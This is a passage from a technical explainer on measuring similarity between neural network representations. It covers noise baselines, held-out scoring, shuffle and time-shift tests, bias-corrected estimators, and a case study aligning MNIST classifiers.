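*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (Pospisil, Larsen and colleagues, 2023) derives the same constant for coordinates that are randomly 1 or −1, and its simulations with normally distributed data agree closely with that constant.

For 20 coordinates and 1,200 inputs, the size of the tropical Pacific test set, noise has an overlap of 0.11. Reducing this to 0.05 would take about 5,800 inputs, or about 220,000 for a layer of 768 coordinates. The formula requires n to be much larger than d. The overlap is about 0.75 when n equals d, and it approaches 1 when d is much larger than n, because random points are then all nearly the same distance apart. Any two sets of such points therefore have nearly the same shape, and a rotation can place every input very close to its counterpart.

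Correlated samples raise the baseline because they contain less independent information. Two unrelated quantities that change slowly can rise and fall together for many months by chance. If every coordinate has a correlation of r between successive months, and this correlation decays geometrically over longer gaps, chance correlations over n months are typically as large as those over n(1 − r²)/(1 + r²) independent inputs. For r = 0.9, 1,200 months are equivalent to about 126 independent inputs, and the overlap of noise rises from 0.11 to roughly a third.

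### Scoring on inputs that the fit did not use

Aligning two models and scoring them on the same inputs is circular, because the fit already chose the map that scores highest on those inputs. Estimating the means and the rotation on one set of inputs, then applying them unchanged to another, avoids this problem. For example, if 1,200 inputs are split in half, two unrelated sets of noise with 20 coordinates each have an overlap of about 0.16 on the half used for fitting. On the other half, the overlap under the fitted rotation averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Computing new singular values from the test half would make the score circular again, because it would fit a second rotation.

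A held-out squared error near twice the target's total variance is a warning sign. Two unrelated clouds with equal total variance give about that error after any rotation, and predicting the target's mean for every input would give half as much.

A random split of a time series puts neighbouring months in both halves, so the test half is not really new. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) predict features of brain recordings from a model's codes, and they avoid this problem by dividing the recordings into contiguous blocks and keeping each block whole. Leaving a gap between blocks would also remove the correlation across their edges.

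Circularity can affect figures as well as scores. Sorting a similarity table to put similar neurons together always produces visible blocks. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) therefore uses separate data to choose the order, then displays the similarities in that order for several models.

A good score on held-out data rules out overfitting, but it does not show what the models share. For example, two image models that both encode little except brightness could also score well.

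### Shuffling the pairs

Real latent coordinates have unequal variances and are rarely normal, so the formula for noise is only a guide. Shuffling measures the baseline on the actual data. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe the procedure:

1. Keep the rows of X in place and put the rows of Y in a random order, so that each input is paired with the wrong code.
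2. Repeat the whole analysis, including the alignment, and record the score.
3. Do this K times. The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1).

They also convert the real score s into a calibrated score,

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

where τ is roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores, and negative results count as zero. For example, an overlap of 0.30 with τ = 0.12 becomes 0.20.

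Any selection made in the analysis should be repeated after every shuffle. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best pair, which favours deep models because they offer more pairs. In each repetition, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to all layers and select the best pair again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also uses this method.

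Calibration can change a conclusion. Gröger and colleagues compared 204 pairs of vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, the Procrustes score correlated at 0.89 with the language model's ability, which seemed to show that better models converge on one geometry. After calibration, the correlation was 0.39. The correlation for a score based on shared nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. This score's baseline depends on the number of neighbours and not on the width of the layer.

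Ordinary shuffling assumes that the inputs are interchangeable. In a time series, it destroys the slow changes that produce chance agreement, so the baseline comes out too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shift one series in time relative to the other and wrap the end around to the beginning. They used this method on codes from models of the images in a television series and from models of electrical brain activity recorded while six people watched it. For one pair of model families, agreement rose with the size of the brain model, but the shifted baseline rose at a similar rate. Agreement was above chance in all but one comparison, but the excess did not grow consistently with size.

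Shifting also has limits. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) warns that a small shift leaves a slowly changing signal almost aligned with itself, and that short recordings allow too few large shifts. Climate data should be shifted by whole years to keep the seasons aligned, so that the test measures agreement beyond the seasonal cycle.

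A low p-value rules out a chance pairing, but with thousands of inputs even a very weak correspondence will produce one.

### Untrained networks

Two untrained networks can agree on new inputs and pass a shuffle test, because they process the same images with the same architecture. In the first half of Kapoor and colleagues' vision networks, untrained pairs reached about 40 per cent of the trained pairs' Procrustes score. Comparing trained pairs with untrained pairs shows how much of the correspondence comes from training.

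Trained and untrained networks need the same preprocessing. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reported that an untrained network resembled activity in the human primary visual cortex more than a trained one did. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) traced this result to a normalisation convention. Without a particular correction, the overall strength of the response to each image dominated the similarities, especially in the untrained network. In a second dataset, with eight people, the untrained network never scored higher than the trained one under the standard normalisation.

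### Changing the reference, the seeds and the inputs

Repeating the analysis with each member as the reference shows whether a result depends on the choice of reference. The maps and axis labels will change, but a claim about the ensemble, such as which inputs the members disagree on, should not.

Comparing each member of an ensemble with a consensus overstates their agreement, because the consensus includes that member. Even if ten members are unrelated, each has a correlation of 1/√10, or about 0.32, with their average when their variances are equal. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026) compares each seed's results with the average of the other nine, and the average of one group of five seeds with that of the other five.

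Error bars should reflect both the choice of seeds and the choice of inputs. Ten seeds form 45 pairs, and one unusual seed affects nine of them, so the pairs are not independent. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data with replacement, should therefore draw seeds rather than pairs and leave out comparisons of a seed with itself. Copies of the same input must stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing.

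Varying only the seeds can make a result look more certain than it is. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, scores for one higher visual area had a standard deviation of at most 0.002 across seeds. But when the choice of images is taken into account, the difference between the untrained and trained networks could be anywhere from −0.014 to 0.004.

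Resampling seeds and inputs together overstates the uncertainty. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) shows this for experiments with several people and several stimuli, and the same argument applies to seeds and inputs. Suppose seeds contribute a variance of 4, inputs 9, and noise specific to each combination 1, for a true total of 14. Resampling seeds alone gives 4 + 1 = 5, and resampling inputs alone gives 9 + 1 = 10. Resampling both counts the noise three times and gives 4 + 9 + 3 = 16. The paper's correction doubles the sum of the first two results and subtracts the third, which gives 2(5 + 10) − 16 = 14.

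Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran several of these checks in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*. They reduced each of 162 models to 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Rankings of the dimensions by this score, based on random samples of 32 models, correlated at 0.97 with the original ranking. Switching to a different collection of images lowered the correlation to 0.81, so the choice of images mattered more than the sampling of models.

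### Estimating similarity from few inputs

The overlap computed on the fitted inputs is too high on average, and the held-out overlap tends to be too low because a rotation estimated from few inputs is not the best one. Reporting both gives a rough range for the value that unlimited data would produce.

Pospisil and colleagues measured the upward bias in two ResNet-50 image classifiers. They took 100 units from the last hidden layer of each and used 432,064 images to establish the true overlap. With small samples, the ordinary estimate was up to three times too high, and the bias fell slowly as they added images. The bias also varied with how evenly the activity was spread over directions, so two pairs of models with the same true similarity could receive different scores.

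Their alternative estimates the sum of the singular values, σ₁ + … + σ_d, without computing them from a noisy matrix. It combines products from different inputs to get unbiased estimates of Σσᵢ², Σσᵢ⁴ and the sums of higher even powers. Because a polynomial in σ² can approximate σ, a weighted sum of these estimates approximates σ₁ + … + σ_d. A more accurate polynomial reduces the bias of the result but increases its variance, and the user sets the largest bias allowed.

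The method also provides confidence intervals, which can be very wide. Pospisil and colleagues compared groups of 40 neurons in mouse visual cortex. With 400 images, the estimates were near 0.5, but the intervals ran from 0 to 1. With about 2,800 images, the intervals narrowed to roughly 0.25 to 0.75. The new estimator was more accurate than the ordinary one when the true similarity was 0, but less accurate when it was 1.

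Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that neither the squared Procrustes distance nor CKA has an unbiased estimator, so no method can completely remove the bias from either. They propose a distance whose square does have one. Like CKA, it compares the two models' centred tables of dot products, but it doesn't divide by the tables' norms. The estimator leaves out terms that compare an input or a neuron with itself, because these would inflate the result. Its error depends on the numbers of inputs and neurons but not on the complexity of the inputs. Xiong and colleagues recommend bootstrapping over inputs and neurons together, except when the distance is close to zero, where the bootstrap is unreliable.

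Their theory treats the neurons as a random sample from a larger population. This assumption suits brain recordings better than an autoencoder, whose latent coordinates are all available. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that when researchers record only some neurons, a version of CKA corrected only for the number of inputs underestimates similarity and can approach zero even for perfectly aligned representations.

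### Five digit classifiers after alignment

In *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, Truong and Phan (2026) ask whether a network keeps detectable features of its own after alignment. They trained five networks with different seeds on MNIST digits. Each had five hidden layers of 512 units and a linear classifier head, which turns the last hidden layer into ten class scores. They continued training until neural collapse, a state in which images of the same class have almost identical codes and the class averages lie at equal angles to one another.

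One network is the donor, B, and another is the recipient, A. Procrustes analysis of their centred activations gives an orthogonal matrix Q from the donor's coordinates to the recipient's. If the donor's head has weights W_B and offsets b_B, and μ_A and μ_B are the mean activations, the head in the recipient's coordinates is

W̃ = W_B Q, b̃ = b_B + W_B μ_B − W̃ μ_A.

The second formula corrects for the different means. When the donor's activations go through the same change of coordinates, the mapped head reproduces the donor's original scores, with a numerical error of about 10⁻¹⁵. This confirms the algebra but not the match between the networks, because it would hold for any orthogonal Q.

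The match was imperfect. Among the first three networks, the relative error in held-out class scores was about 13 per cent. Across all 20 ordered pairs of the five networks, it ranged from 12 to 19 per cent.

#### The undetermined part of the rotation

Truong and Phan fitted Q using calibration images that produced activity in only 45 to 50 of the 512 directions, not counting extremely weak ones. The fit therefore leaves Q undetermined in the other 460 or so, where the singular values are essentially zero. More images of the same kind would not help much, because neural collapse confines their codes to the same few directions.

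To test whether this freedom caused the error, Truong and Phan kept the determined part of Q fixed and replaced the rest with random orthogonal maps. The class scores on held-out images did not measurably change, and almost none of the recipient's activity on these images lay in the undetermined directions. The error therefore arises in the directions that the calibration images cover.

The error also varied little with the choice of calibration images. Across ten independent sets of 1,000 images, its standard deviation was at most 0.0001 for each pair. It varied more with the choice of recipient, averaging 0.138 with one network as the recipient and 0.164 with another.

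#### Identifying the donor

Next, Truong and Phan made a "fingerprint" for each donor in each recipient. They fed the recipient's activations to the mapped head, subtracted each image's mean score, averaged the results by class, and scaled the resulting 10 × 10 table to length 1. They used one set of 1,000 images to make a template for each donor and a separate set to make the fingerprints to identify. They subtracted the recipient's average template from both, then assigned each fingerprint to the donor with the most similar template.

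All 20 identifications were correct, whereas guessing would get five right on average. Only one of the 120 ways of relabelling five donors matches every result, so the p-value is 1/120, or 0.0083, the lowest this test can give. Fingerprints built only from per-class accuracy did no better than guessing.

An earlier version of the analysis had a leak because it subtracted an average calculated from the same fingerprints it was identifying. Correcting this raised the distance between a fingerprint and its own template from at most 0.0001 to between 0.004 and 0.028, but the nearest wrong template was still at least 0.86 further away than the right one.

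Those margins make the networks look more different than they are, because subtracting the average leaves only small deviations to compare. Without the subtraction, the median margin was 0.006, which corresponds to an angle of about 6 degrees between fingerprints.

Truong and Phan conclude that donor-specific differences remain detectable after alignment. They don't claim that these differences would survive if someone transplanted the donor's head into another network and resumed training. Each template and its matching fingerprint also use the same fitted Q, so if Q fits one pair of networks badly in a consistent way, the misfit appears in both and helps to identify the donor. Using separate images doesn't fix this. A stronger test would use the donor's own class scores as the template, since these need no alignment.

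### Three causes of a poor match

A high error after alignment can mean that there were too few paired inputs, that the class of maps was too narrow, or that the models learned different things. To help separate these causes, a researcher can add paired inputs and allow a wider class of maps, checking whether each change lowers held-out error.

| Cause | Fitted and held-out error | Effect of more paired inputs | Effect of a wider map |
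|---|---|---|---|
| Too few data | Held-out error much higher | Held-out error falls | Held-out error often rises |
| Map class too narrow | Similar, both high | Little change | Held-out error falls |
| Models learned different things | Similar, both high | Little change | Little change |

Members D and E of the running example illustrate the last two rows. A linear map can align D with A, but a rotation cannot. No map can recover A's second axis from E. Predicting each model's coordinates from the other's shows which model lacks the information.

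The wider map should reproduce the target's codes as well as give good outputs. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained connecting layers between small image classifiers. Accuracy could be high even when they joined a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect the connecting layer finds codes that work in the second network without resembling its usual ones.

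Unstable measurements can also lower a score. When Mahner and colleagues repeated their analysis on the same model, the median agreement was 0.84 instead of 1, which makes 0.84 the practical maximum. Their most widely shared dimension scored 0.54, or 64 per cent of that maximum.

The error for the digit classifiers was stable across calibration sets, so it is unlikely to come from too little data. Part of it could come from scale, since the average length of the activations differed by up to 7 per cent between networks and Q cannot change lengths. Truong and Phan did not report a fit with a scale factor or a general linear map, so their 13 per cent error could come from either too narrow a class of maps or real differences in what the networks learned.
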